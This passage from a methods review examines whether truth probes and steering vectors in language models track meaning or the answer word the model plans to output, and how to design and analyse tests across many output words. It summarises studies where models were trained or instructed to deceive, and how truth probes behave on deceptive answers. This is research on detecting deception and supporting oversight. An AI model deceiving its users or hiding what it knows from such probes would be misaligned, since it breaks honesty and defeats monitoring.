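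This design has an advantage over most steering experiments because it can change meaning and vocabulary separately. Researchers can swap the operation or the input word to test one set of features on answers in several languages, or swap the language to keep the question the same and change only the words for the answer.

The evidence covers one problem in one model, so it is narrower than that of Dumas and colleagues, who used 200 pairs of prompts in their first experiment and repeated their main finding in several models. The swaps could also require about four times the usual activation. An intervention that strong shows that the shared features can produce the right answer in each language, but it is less clear how much they contribute at their normal strength, when other features may contribute too.

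Shared features do not guarantee equal performance either. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, describes models that answer a question requiring several facts in English but fail on the same question in another language. If an intervention works in English and fails in Swahili, the researcher needs to know whether the model could answer the Swahili question without the intervention. Chinchilla's number labels raised the same difficulty.

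## Probes for truth and causal direction under different answer words

A probe for truth can depend on an answer word even though its training doesn't use the model's answers. Such probes usually read the last position of the prompt, where the model computes its next word. If the prompt contains the question "Is this statement true?" and the model usually answers correctly, then it is about to output "Yes" for nearly every true statement in the training data and "No" for nearly every false one. The probe can therefore reach high accuracy by detecting the upcoming answer word.

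*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes experiments in which Long and colleagues gave models factual statements with a truthful, deceptive or neutral instruction. Linear probes could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions. Their accuracy peaked about halfway through the network, around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct.

### Four cells that separate truth from the planned word

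To separate the two, the researcher has to change which word means "true":

| Statement | "Yes" means true | "Yes" means false |
|---|---|---|
| True ("Paris is in France") | Yes | No |
| False ("Paris is in Spain") | No | Yes |

In the first column, truth and the planned word always agree if the model answers correctly, so more data from that column can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for the word. In the second column, truth and the planned word always disagree, so a frozen probe for truth should still score true statements higher than false ones, while a frozen probe for the word "Yes" should score them lower.

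A probe may also read a mixture of truth and the planned word. Suppose the activation contains two numbers, one for truth (1 or −1) and a larger one for the planned word (3 for "Yes", −3 for "No"). The probe that separates true from false statements in the first column by the widest margin gives these numbers weights of 1 and 3, so a true statement scores 1 + 9 = 10 and a false one scores −10. In the second column, a true statement has the activation (1, −3) and scores 1 − 9 = −8, and a false one scores 8. The probe now ranks the false statement above the true one in every pair, although the activation still encodes truth in the same way.

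If the researcher trains the probe on all four cells, the planned word no longer predicts truth, and the probe has to use the first number. A linear probe can't compute truth from the planned word and the meaning of "Yes" if the activation holds them only as separate features, because neither predicts truth on its own. Success on all four cells is therefore much better evidence for a representation of truth than success on two.

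Studies of this kind usually report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0.

### A secret bit and changing letters

Jayabahu (2026) turned a very similar design into a game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user claims to be either an ally, to whom the model should report the bit, or a rival, to whom it should report the opposite. The prompt also gives a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the letters and their meanings change from trial to trial.

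With that code and a secret bit of 1, the model should reply K to an ally and L to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer always agree, but the letter varies, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the letter alone.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it gave rivals false answers on every evaluated trial. A truth probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, averaged over three training runs of the model. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. Someone with only the first probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it.

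The letters changed throughout, so the first probe must have tracked something closer to the meaning of the coming answer (0 or 1) than to its token. To isolate truth, a researcher therefore has to change the output words and also include cases where the model should give the false answer. In Mistral-7B, one final-layer probe could also predict the letter itself, with an AUROC of 0.975, while another predicted the true bit perfectly.

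In this Mistral model and in one trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on ally trials did not reverse on rival trials. It scored 0.969 and 0.815 respectively. These models had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so their planned answer was unrelated to the truth rather than opposed to it. This fits the idea that a planned false answer causes the reversal.

In a simpler version of the game, where the model answers with the digit itself, Jayabahu took the standard precaution of removing the direction that separates the unembedding rows of the two digits, then refitted the probe. The score stayed at 0.000 in a reward-trained Gemma model and fell only from 0.998 to 0.997 in a Llama model instructed to deceive rivals. Removing the direct effect on the answer tokens does not remove other traces of the planned answer.

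The perfect score of the second probe has a less interesting explanation, because the prompt states the bit and the probe may be reading a copy of it. The bit was readable by layer 4. Jayabahu therefore ran another version in which the model has to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so it was probably not reading a copied prompt token. But no model in this version answered rivals falsely with any reliability, so the result doesn't cover the case that matters most. (The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples.)

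Jayabahu also compared frozen and refitted probes on 14 variants of the system prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, again with digits as answers. Probes refitted to each variant's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one variant, both probes were perfect on ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Testing a probe on more examples of the kind it was trained on would not have revealed this difference.

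Refitting probes sometimes works better than freezing their directions. When a reward-trained Gemma had to infer the bit, directions learned from prompts that stated it fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

The direction that best predicted the truth had less influence on the answers. In one model with an instruction to deceive, adding the direction from ally trials moved the share of truthful answers between 0.161 and 0.929 when the bit was 1. Adding the direction from both kinds of trial moved it only between 0.365 and 0.524. One would expect this if the ally-trial direction contains part of the planned answer. Choosing a truth direction by its effect on the output would have selected the ally-trial direction, even though it predicted the truth less well.

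### Causal direction and a wrong "Yes" or "No"

A model's mistakes can also help separate a property from the word the model plans to output. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, used CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions about short stories. They focused on 80 questions where the story contradicts common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe at the last position on questions that agree with common sense, then froze it.

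On the 80 questions, the probe recovered the causal direction the story supports with at least 96.9 per cent accuracy in all nine instruction-tuned models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' "Yes" and "No" answers were right only 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time. The smallest gap between probe and answer accuracy for any model was 47 percentage points.

A probe that read only the planned word would have been no more accurate than the models' answers, so the gap between probe and answer accuracy rules out the simplest version of the confound. The right answer was not ready to be output at an earlier layer either. When Ding and Zhang passed intermediate activations directly through the unembedding, accuracy was 0.500 to 0.583.

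But the probe's label was also partly confounded with the form of the question, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge. Each question came with a reversed version that asked whether the effect causes the cause. The probe's scores also appear to be based on both versions of every question, while the "Yes" and "No" scores are based on 80 answers, so the scores may not be directly comparable.

In controls for wording, removing the causal verbs from a story, or adding "a causes b" when the evidence contradicted it, did not mislead the probe on Qwen2.5-14B. The probe also distinguished direct causes from common causes and mere correlations in six families of matched questions. Probes trained on random labels as a control averaged 0.64 to 0.69, far below probes trained on the real labels.

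In one of these tests, the researchers kept two closely matched families out of training. The probe scored only 0.083 on one of them, even though the model's answers there were all correct, so the output was a better guide than the probe to what the model had worked out.

### From real words to nonsense words

Ding and Zhang tested whether the probe depended on familiar causes and effects by applying it to CounterBench, a benchmark that uses invented names in place of real things. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the frozen probe scored 0.844 and 0.913 on two sets of questions. At layer 16, which they had used for other experiments, it scored 0.506 and 0.606. They chose layer 24 after seeing the transfer results, so the layer 24 scores are probably somewhat inflated.

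Rephrasing the questions was a harder test. Across five templates, including a Chinese one, probes refitted to each template always scored above 0.95, but a probe fitted on one template and applied unchanged to the others averaged 0.672. Refitting makes the method look more general than any single direction it finds, as with CausalGym's subspaces for unrelated words.

These experiments changed words in the question, but in an appendix Ding and Zhang changed the answer words. They asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer with "Yes" or "No", "True" or "False", the Chinese equivalents "shì" or "fǒu", or A or B. The model's accuracy stayed below 0.4 with all four pairs. However, they compared these accuracies with the probe's score on the original prompt and did not apply the probe to the new prompts. The experiment therefore shows that the model's mistakes persist when the answer words change, but doesn't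 test whether the probe still works.

The correct answer was always "Yes", "True", "shì" or A, so a tendency to say "No" would lower the accuracy in every format. The fixed order also makes their most striking result harder to interpret. Qwen chose correctly 98.8 per cent of the time when the options spelled out the two causal directions, with the correct one as A, compared with 26.3 per cent for the ordinary question. A model that always answered A would score 100 per cent. Qwen did not always answer A, since it got most questions wrong when A stood for "Yes", but Ding and Zhang would have to swap the options to measure the effect of the order.

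They also tried to show that the activations can correct wrong answers. On 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong, they replaced its last-position activation after the final layer with one from a commonsense question that it got right. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 for a randomly chosen activation. But a patch after the final layer makes the model give the other question's answer, which is correct whenever the two questions have the same answer, even if the activation contains nothing about causes.

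### The last word of the prompt is not the next word of the answer

Truth probes often read the last token of a statement or question, so a researcher may want to vary that token. This control is useful, but it differs from varying the output token.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared a bare statement ("The city of Paris is in France.") with the same statement placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth directions for simple facts in the two versions were almost perpendicular.

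The final punctuation mark explains little of the difference between the bare statement, which ends in a full stop, and the question, which ends in a colon. The direction hardly changed when Poulis and colleagues replaced the colon after "Answer" with a full stop, especially in the later layers, where the probes work well. But when they kept the question and dropped "Answer" altogether, the direction moved back close to that of the bare statement. So the question changed the direction only when a cue to answer came after the statement.

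The model's planned answer could explain the change in direction, since the model has to produce a verdict after "Answer:" but may continue in many ways after "France." However, Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the outputs, so they can't show that the new direction depends on the word the model is about to produce. An "Answer:" cue also changed the direction, though less strongly, when the sentence before the statement was "Green table running bright.", so the cue has some effect without a question.

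They also varied the requested answer. One prompt asked whether the statement was "TRUE or FALSE", and another, meant to elicit "Yes" or "No", asked whether the model was able to evaluate the statement's truthfulness. The directions from all the prompts with instructions were very similar. But "True" and "Yes" both go with true statements, so directions for affirmative answers would also be similar across these prompts. (Taken literally, the second prompt asks about the model's ability, so "Yes" could be the right answer for every statement.) No prompt made "Yes" mean false, so these results fill only the first column of the four-cell table.

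Steering evidence has the same gap. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that changing the answer words to "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false" did not significantly change the results of interventions with truth directions. When the prompt did not restrict the answer, models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein" after the intervention. The directions evidently affect more than one token, but they may promote agreement or disagreement in general.

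### Adding "True" or "False" to the prompt

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used all four cells, but put the word in the input. They took a model's own answer to a trivia question, appended "True" or "False", and trained a probe at the appended word to predict whether the word fitted:

| Model's answer | "True" appended | "False" appended |
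|---|---|---|
| Correct | fits | does not fit |
| Wrong | does not fit | fits |

All four combinations were equally common in training, so neither the word nor the length or style of the answer was predictive on its own. But if short answers are more often correct, a probe with hidden layers could combine the two and learn that "True" fits short answers and "False" fits long ones. Bhandari and colleagues raise a similar worry. A linear probe can't combine separate features in this way, so its scores are better evidence that the model has compared the word with the answer. The best linear probes reached AUROCs of 0.71 in Gemma-2-2b, 0.61 in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.63 in Qwen2.5-3B.

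The researchers then froze the probes and applied them at the end of the model's answer, with no word appended. The table compares their results with those of a probe trained at that position. All of these probes have hidden layers.

| Model | Trained and tested with the word | Trained with the word, tested without it | Trained and tested without the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
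| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | not significant | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | not significant | 0.62 |

Two of Llama's linear probes transferred weakly, at about 0.56, and none of Qwen's transferred. The last column shows that Llama's activations contained plenty of information about correctness without the word, but the frozen probe could not use it.

This failure is not very surprising, because the probe learned to reverse its prediction when the word was "False", and without a word nothing determines whether the prediction should be reversed. Gemma's probe seems to have treated a missing word much like "True". For the same reason, the differences between models don't show which models represent correctness more abstractly.

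Training with both words seemed to help on new datasets. Probes trained this way on one set of trivia questions beat ordinary correctness probes in five of six comparisons on two other datasets. But the two kinds of probe also read different positions, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. The study also did not change the word that the model was about to write, because "True" and "False" were part of the prompt.

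### How much the wording gives away

A probe may also succeed on new data because the statements contain similar clues. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) measured this for Marks and Tegmark's truth probes by training classifiers on counts of short strings of characters and words in the statements, without using a language model.

Within most datasets, these classifiers performed near chance. But they scored 0.97 to 0.99 on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a high probe score on those statements shows little about the model.

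The wording gave no help between datasets. A classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 0.49 on statements about Spanish–English translations, where the published probes reached 0.97. A classifier trained on statements about cities and their negations scored 0.50 on negated translations, where the probes reached 0.96 to 0.99. Garg expresses such results as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, which for the first transfer is

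$$\frac{0.97-0.49}{1-0.49}\approx 0.94.$$

The same baseline can weaken the evidence from probes. Using only the wording of conversations, it scored 0.92 to 0.98 at predicting a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, while published probes scored 0.94 to 0.98.

A wording baseline uses only the text, so it can't show whether a probe is reading the planned answer. This limitation matters less for Marks and Tegmark's probes, because their prompts had no instruction to judge the statement and so no obvious "Yes" or "No" to plan. For a probe that reads the position after a question, researchers need both the baseline and prompts in which the answer words swap meanings.

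The baseline also has to match the transfer. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones at layers 4 to 10, but worked on both from the middle layers onward. Adding "not" to the statement reversed the early-layer probes as completely as the rival's question reversed Jayabahu's.

### Medical triage by letter and in free text

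The answer format can change a model's decision as well as what a probe reads. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave three models 60 descriptions of patients and asked how urgently each patient needed care. The models either chose one of four options, ranging from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department), or replied in free text. Each description was identical in both formats, and the multiple-choice instructions came after it.

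Free text raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 55.0 to 71.7 per cent, but lowered that of Gemma 3 12B from 81.7 to 71.7. Qwen3-8B also did worse in free text, by 6.7 points, though that difference was not significant.

The answer format influenced the decision most in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B. For patients who should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (option C), the model was right in 10 per cent of cases when it answered with a letter and 80 per cent when it answered in free text. With letters, it tended to choose B, a visit within a few weeks.

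The small model's poor result depended on the original pairing of letters and recommendations, not on a fixed preference for the letter B. When the researchers tried all 23 other ways of assigning the letters to the four options, the models chose the same recommendation 64 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, while their choice of letter was no more consistent than chance. Averaged over these assignments, the small model's accuracy rose to 69.8 per cent, almost the same as in free text. In general, the content of an option influenced the models' choices more than its letter did, unlike in the steering experiments that reassigned A, B and C.

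Fraile Navarro and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether a case was an emergency. On the patient's description, the probes' AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00, with no significant difference between formats. The architecture more or less guarantees this agreement, because the activations for the description can't depend on instructions that come later.

At the last position before the answer, the probes did worse:

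| Model | Description, letters | Description, free text | Last position, letters | Last position, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The researchers conclude that the format mostly affects how the model turns what it has read into an answer. But the scores fell about as much with free text as with letters, so the drop can't explain why the two formats gave different answers. When answering by letter, Qwen still chose an acceptable option in 75 per cent of cases, so it must have used information that the probe at this layer and position missed.

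They reach the same conclusion from the features active just before the answer. In both Gemma models, features that respond most strongly to the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91 per cent of the direct contributions to the letter scores, and the medical features they had identified accounted for none. This calculation leaves out effects that pass through later layers. Intervening on format-linked features in the smaller Gemma changed at most 2 of 60 answers.

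The researchers trained a separate probe for each format. Reshuffling the lists changed the output letters in 23 ways, but the researchers did not test any frozen probe on the reshuffled lists.

Free text is not a neutral standard for judging letter answers either. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examined 720 free-text answers from six frontier models. In 60 per cent of them, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the model had not been told, such as a blood sugar reading. To compare the formats, a judge had to convert each of these answers into a single letter.

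## Designing a test with several output words

In many of these experiments, the prompt, the format or the task changed along with the output words, which made failures hard to interpret. In a better design, the claim determines which output words to test. Those two words are enough if a researcher claims only that a vector raises "great" over "terrible", but a claim that it changes the model's estimate of a film also requires answers for which a changed estimate and a mere preference for "great" would predict different results.

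### What each kind of change rules out

Suppose a vector makes a model judge film reviews more favourably. The researcher built it with the answers "great" and "terrible", or with A for favourable and B for unfavourable, and then applies it unchanged when the prompt calls for other answers.

| Change | Example | Success rules out that the vector | It may still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | "wonderful" and "awful" | raises only "great" | raise all words of praise |
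| Reassigned labels | A = unfavourable, B = favourable | always raises A | favour a row, if "favourable" stays in the same one |
| New label sets | X and Y, or 1 and 2 | works only on A and B | favour the first label of any set |
| Other languages | "génial" and "nul" | works only on English words | raise praise in every language |
| Answers of several tokens | "worth seeing" and "worth skipping" | affects only the first token | raise longer expressions of praise |
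| Free text | a short written verdict | works only when the prompt dictates the answers | make the wording warmer without changing the verdict |

Synonyms and translations have the same weakness, because a word of praise still means that the film is good. To change that, the researcher has to reverse the question or reassign the labels. A test of the variable claim needs at least one of these changes, however many new words it includes.

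Longer answers are most useful when they start with the same word. "Worth seeing" and "worth skipping" differ only in the second word, so the vector has to affect that word to change the answer. Free text is a broader test, but someone has to rate it, preferably without knowing which answers came from the modified model.

Crossing every change with every other requires many conditions, such as the 108 in the NormBank study. Changing one thing at a time and then everything at once requires fewer. If the vector works after each single change but fails when all the changes are combined, the researcher also needs to test some of the intermediate combinations.

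### Words that make a test too easy or too hard

A failed intervention shows very little if the unmodified model can't do the task with the new words. The researcher should therefore run the model without any intervention first, drop words on which its accuracy is below a threshold fixed in advance, and report how many were dropped. The claim then covers only words with which the model can do the task.

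Tokenisation causes more mundane trouble. Common words are often single tokens and rare ones usually are not, and a capital letter or a leading space can turn the same word into a different token. If two answers begin with the same token, the logit difference at the first step is exactly zero whatever the intervention does. For an answer made of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$, the researcher can add up the log probabilities along the way:

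$$\log P(t_1\dots t_m)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(t_i\mid \text{prompt},t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

The difference between two such sums equals the logit difference when both answers are single tokens, so the same measure works for short and long answers. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. It is the change in this difference after the intervention that matters, because the change leaves out the head start of the shorter answer. (The researcher also has to decide whether to keep intervening while the model writes the later tokens, and to do the same for every answer.)

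Models also score some words higher than others before any intervention. After a favourable review, "good" may start 5 logits above "superb". Subtracting the original scores removes this gap from the measured effect, but the gap still influences the model's final answer. An intervention that raises "superb" by 2 logits relative to "good" would still leave "good" with the higher score.

A test can be too easy when the new words resemble the old ones in the unembedding. Let $c$ be the difference between the unembedding rows of the trained pair and $c'$ the difference for a new pair. Leaving normalisation aside, a vector along $c$, added to the last activation, moves the new pair by

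$$\frac{c\cdot c'}{c\cdot c}$$

times as much as the old one. If the two differences have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.6, then 60 per cent of the effect carries over even though the vector consists of nothing but a preference for the trained words.

This gives a baseline. The researcher scales $c$ until it has the same effect on the trained pair as the learned vector, then adds the scaled $c$ in place of the learned vector and measures the new pair. If the learned vector does no better than the scaled $c$ on the new pair, the test provides no evidence that it does anything more general. The test is harder when the new pair has a low similarity to the trained one.

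### One word with a thousand prompts

Researchers usually vary the prompts much more than the answer words. The *PatchLens* paper describes ordinary practice in activation patching as a sweep over layers, positions and pairs of prompts. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026), a patching study, computes its error bars by resampling the source prompts 1,000 times. Such error bars show how much a result might change with other prompts if the answer words stay the same.

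Psychologists have argued about a very similar problem for half a century. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate it with a pet-food company that compares two recipes over 56 meals fed to only seven cats. Because each cat has its own tastes, these meals are weaker evidence about cats in general than 56 meals fed to 56 cats. Similarly, many prompts that test only a few output words are weaker evidence about output words in general than the same number of prompts spread across many words.

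In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described a mistake he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers treated their participants as a sample from a population, but treated the words they tested as the only ones of interest. As Barr and colleagues summarise it, Clark argued that words have idiosyncrasies just as people do, and that the analysis has to account for both.

Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine two titles for the same brain-imaging paper. One reports a stronger response to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", while the other reports a stronger response to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second, but the usual analysis doesn't provide statistical support for it. Of 100 randomly chosen imaging experiments, 63 used several stimuli and clearly called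 for generalisation beyond them. Westfall and colleagues knew of no study in the field that had modelled both participants and stimuli as samples.

Yarkoni broadened this criticism in *The generalizability crisis*, arguing that psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample, but few do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites they clearly want to generalise over. Researchers who measure "great" against "terrible" and draw a conclusion about "sentiment" are also basing a broad claim on a narrow measurement.

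### How much the words contribute to the error

Suppose the effect of an intervention varies between words with a standard deviation of $s_w$, and between prompts for the same word with a standard deviation of $s_e$. If a researcher tests $k$ words with $n$ different prompts each, the variance of the mean effect is

$$\frac{s_w^2}{k}+\frac{s_e^2}{kn}.$$

More prompts reduce only the part that contains $s_e$. Take $s_w=0.3$ and $s_e=1$, and a budget of 1,000 prompts:

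| Words | Prompts per word | Standard error | Standard error if we ignore differences between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With one word, the standard error would still be 0.30 even with a million prompts, but resampling the prompts would make the result look extremely precise. This problem disappears in the last row because each prompt has its own word. Westfall and colleagues make the corresponding point about participants who each see entirely different stimuli.

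Testing only one word can greatly increase the rate of false positives for claims about the whole family of words. If the average effect over the family is zero and the effects follow a normal distribution, a test on one word with 1,000 prompts would come out significant at the 5 per cent level about 84 per cent of the time. Each of these results would probably reflect a real effect for the word tested, even though the family has no average effect. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with words in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found false-positive rates at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

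Adding participants without adding stimuli makes the overstatement worse. In simulations by Westfall and colleagues, with moderate differences between stimuli, a proper analysis reduced the standardised effect by an average of 17 per cent when 16 participants saw 64 stimuli, and by 67 per cent when 64 participants saw 16 stimuli. A study with thousands of prompts and two answer words resembles the second design, but with a greater imbalance.

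The simplest adequate analysis averages over the prompts for each word and treats those averages as the data. With ten words, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the mean, but with two words it extends 12.7, so two words are hardly enough to generalise from. Researchers also have to base their conclusions on this analysis. *On the use of multilevel modeling* (2007) mentions psychology papers that report an analysis over words but draw their conclusions from the analysis over participants, even when the effect over words isn't significant.

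If the researcher uses the same $n$ reviews with every word, some reviews will show a larger effect whatever the word. This adds a further term, $s_p^2/n$, where $s_p$ is the spread between reviews, and using more words doesn't reduce it. A mixed-effects model can estimate all these sources of variation together. Barr and colleagues warn that the model must let the size of the effect vary from word to word, because a model that gives each word only its own baseline can have a very high rate of false positives.

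### Where the words come from

The formula assumes that the $k$ words are a random sample from the family the claim is about. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) argue that many language materials must be treated as a sample, because there are too many possible words and sentences to list. Output tokens are sometimes an exception. If a claim is only about the labels A to D, a researcher can test all four, so differences between labels add no uncertainty. These differences do add uncertainty if the claim is about labels in general.

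Besides sampling items, a study can control the differences between them by matching or counterbalancing, as Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999) discuss in *How to deal with 'the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*. Letting each letter stand for each category equally often is a form of counterbalancing. It removes a constant preference for C from the average, so reassigning letters is worthwhile even in a small study, but it doesn't show that the result holds for Q or 3.

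In practice people choose the words that come to mind, and may try a few before settling on a list. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets*, a paper on spoken-word experiments, lists the choice of stimuli among the decisions that can inflate false positives. If the effects of 20 words average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the largest will be about 0.56 by chance. It is safer to set a rule before the experiment, such as including all adjectives in a published sentiment list that the unmodified model uses correctly in at least 80 per cent of prompts, and then draw at random from the words that qualify.

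Ten words that behave alike also give less information than ten unrelated words. If the departures of ten near-synonyms from the family's average effect have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the standard error with 100 prompts per word rises from 0.10 to 0.22, which is no better than two unrelated words would give. This is likely to happen when the words have nearly parallel unembedding rows.

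### Logit difference, probability or accuracy

When the output words differ in frequency, the choice of measure greatly affects how well an intervention seems to work on each one. Suppose an intervention raises the score of one word by 2 and leaves every other score unchanged. A word with a probability of 1 per cent rises to 7 per cent, one at 50 per cent rises to 88, and one at 95 per cent rises to 99. Measured in probability, the intervention seems to work much better on the second word than on the others, although the score rose by 2 in each case.

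Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared ways to measure the effect of patching on a task where GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with one of two names. They generally advise against using probability because it can't fall below zero. When they changed the prompt so that the other name was correct, the original name had an average probability of only 0.03. Patching a head that works against the right name could therefore lower it by at most 0.03, barely more than the 0.027 drop they required to detect one. One of the two heads known to have this effect scored −0.022 and went undetected. With three unrelated names in the prompt, the original name's probability was about 0.0005, and neither head was detected using probability, though both were still detected using the logit difference.

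The choice of measure can also change where a mechanism appears to be. Using factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token had 4.33 times the total effect of those at its middle tokens when they measured probability, but 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also describe pitfalls in choosing a measure.

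Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, partly because it cancels anything that raises the logits of both answers equally. For example, a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the difference between two of them. This helps when testing new words, but the measure doesn't cancel the effect of a head that raises only one of the names, so a single pair of words can still mislead a researcher.

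They also divide each effect by the gap between the two original runs, so that 1 means the patch restored the full difference. This makes effects easier to compare across words. For example, suppose changing the review changes the difference between the scores for "great" and "terrible" by 6, and the difference between "good" and "bad" by 3. Patching effects of 3 and 1.5 would then both equal 0.5. The ratio is unstable when the gap is close to zero, which happens for words that the model can't use properly. The accuracy check should therefore come first.

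Accuracy depends on the model's starting preference. An effect of 2 logits changes every answer where the desired word was 1 logit behind and none where it was 5 behind. Accuracy is still worth reporting next to the logit difference because it shows whether the model would give the answer. The combined probability of the permitted answers helps for the same reason. Zhang and Nanda consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the full distribution over tokens with that of the original run, a reasonable alternative for finding circuits. It doesn't show which words account for a mismatch, so a study of output words should also report the individual scores.

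### The average word and the worst word

The mean effect can be estimated precisely even when the intervention fails on some words. With a mean effect of 0.5 and $s_w=0.3$, about one word in twenty moves the wrong way, and testing more words will not change that proportion. A report should therefore give the spread between words, or the effect on each word, along with the mean.

The result for the worst output word matters most when the claim is universal or when a single failure would be serious. Someone who says that a vector shifts the verdict "whatever the answer format" has to explain every format in which it doesn't. The worst word also matters most for a monitor that has to work on new answers. If the claim is only that a method usually transfers, the mean and the share of words with the wrong sign are more informative.

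But the lowest of many noisy estimates will look low even if all words respond equally. With 100 words, 10 prompts each and $s_e=1$ as before, the lowest average would fall about 0.8 below the mean by chance. With ten words and 100 prompts each, it would fall only about 0.15 below. So although using more words improves the estimate of the mean, judging the worst word reliably takes more prompts per word. A researcher can also avoid this bias by identifying the worst word on half of the prompts and measuring it again on the other half.

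### Words kept out of training

Training on several pairs of words makes it harder for a method to succeed by relying on a single token contrast, but a subspace with enough dimensions can still fit each pair separately. To find out whether this happened, the researcher has to freeze the subspace and test it on words that weren't used in training. Testing the old words in new prompts wouldn't show this, and neither would retraining on unrelated targets such as "dog" and "give".

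With ten pairs, a researcher could train on eight, test on the remaining two, and repeat until every pair has been left out once. Close synonyms should stay on the same side of the split, since training on "wonderful" makes "marvellous" an easy test. The researcher must also choose the layer, position and strength without using the held-out words. A version refitted to the held-out words shows how large an effect was possible on those words.

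Two held-out sets are helpful. The first contains words drawn by the same rule as the training words, and it tests the family claim. The second uses reassigned labels or reversed questions to test the variable claim. If the subspace fails only on the second set, it probably captures something that the words in the family share and that is tied to their meaning.

### The same question about models

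In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks when a mechanism found in one model should also exist in others. Trott defines a model by its architecture, initial weights and training data, and mentions in a footnote that particular prompts could be a further dimension. Output words could be another dimension.

Two models can correspond in what a component does, where it sits, when it forms during training, how it interacts with other components, or which region of the weights or activations it occupies. Trott tried this out on attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes. The heads formed at about the same time in all of them, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but not in the same places. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.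 (Trott measured where these heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.)

The distinction is just as useful for words. If a vector fails the frozen test but a refitted one succeeds at the same layer and position, the two sets of answers share a location but not a direction, and a paper should report the finding that way.

Trott grants that generalisation is not a concern for someone who only wants to describe an individual case. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose probe will only ever read the answer to one fixed question doesn't need to test other words. For broader claims, a random sample of words in one model provides evidence only about that model. Differences between models are a separate source of error, which a researcher can reduce only by repeating the test in more models. Trott points out that even this is difficult, because the available models are not a representative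 sample of the possible ones.
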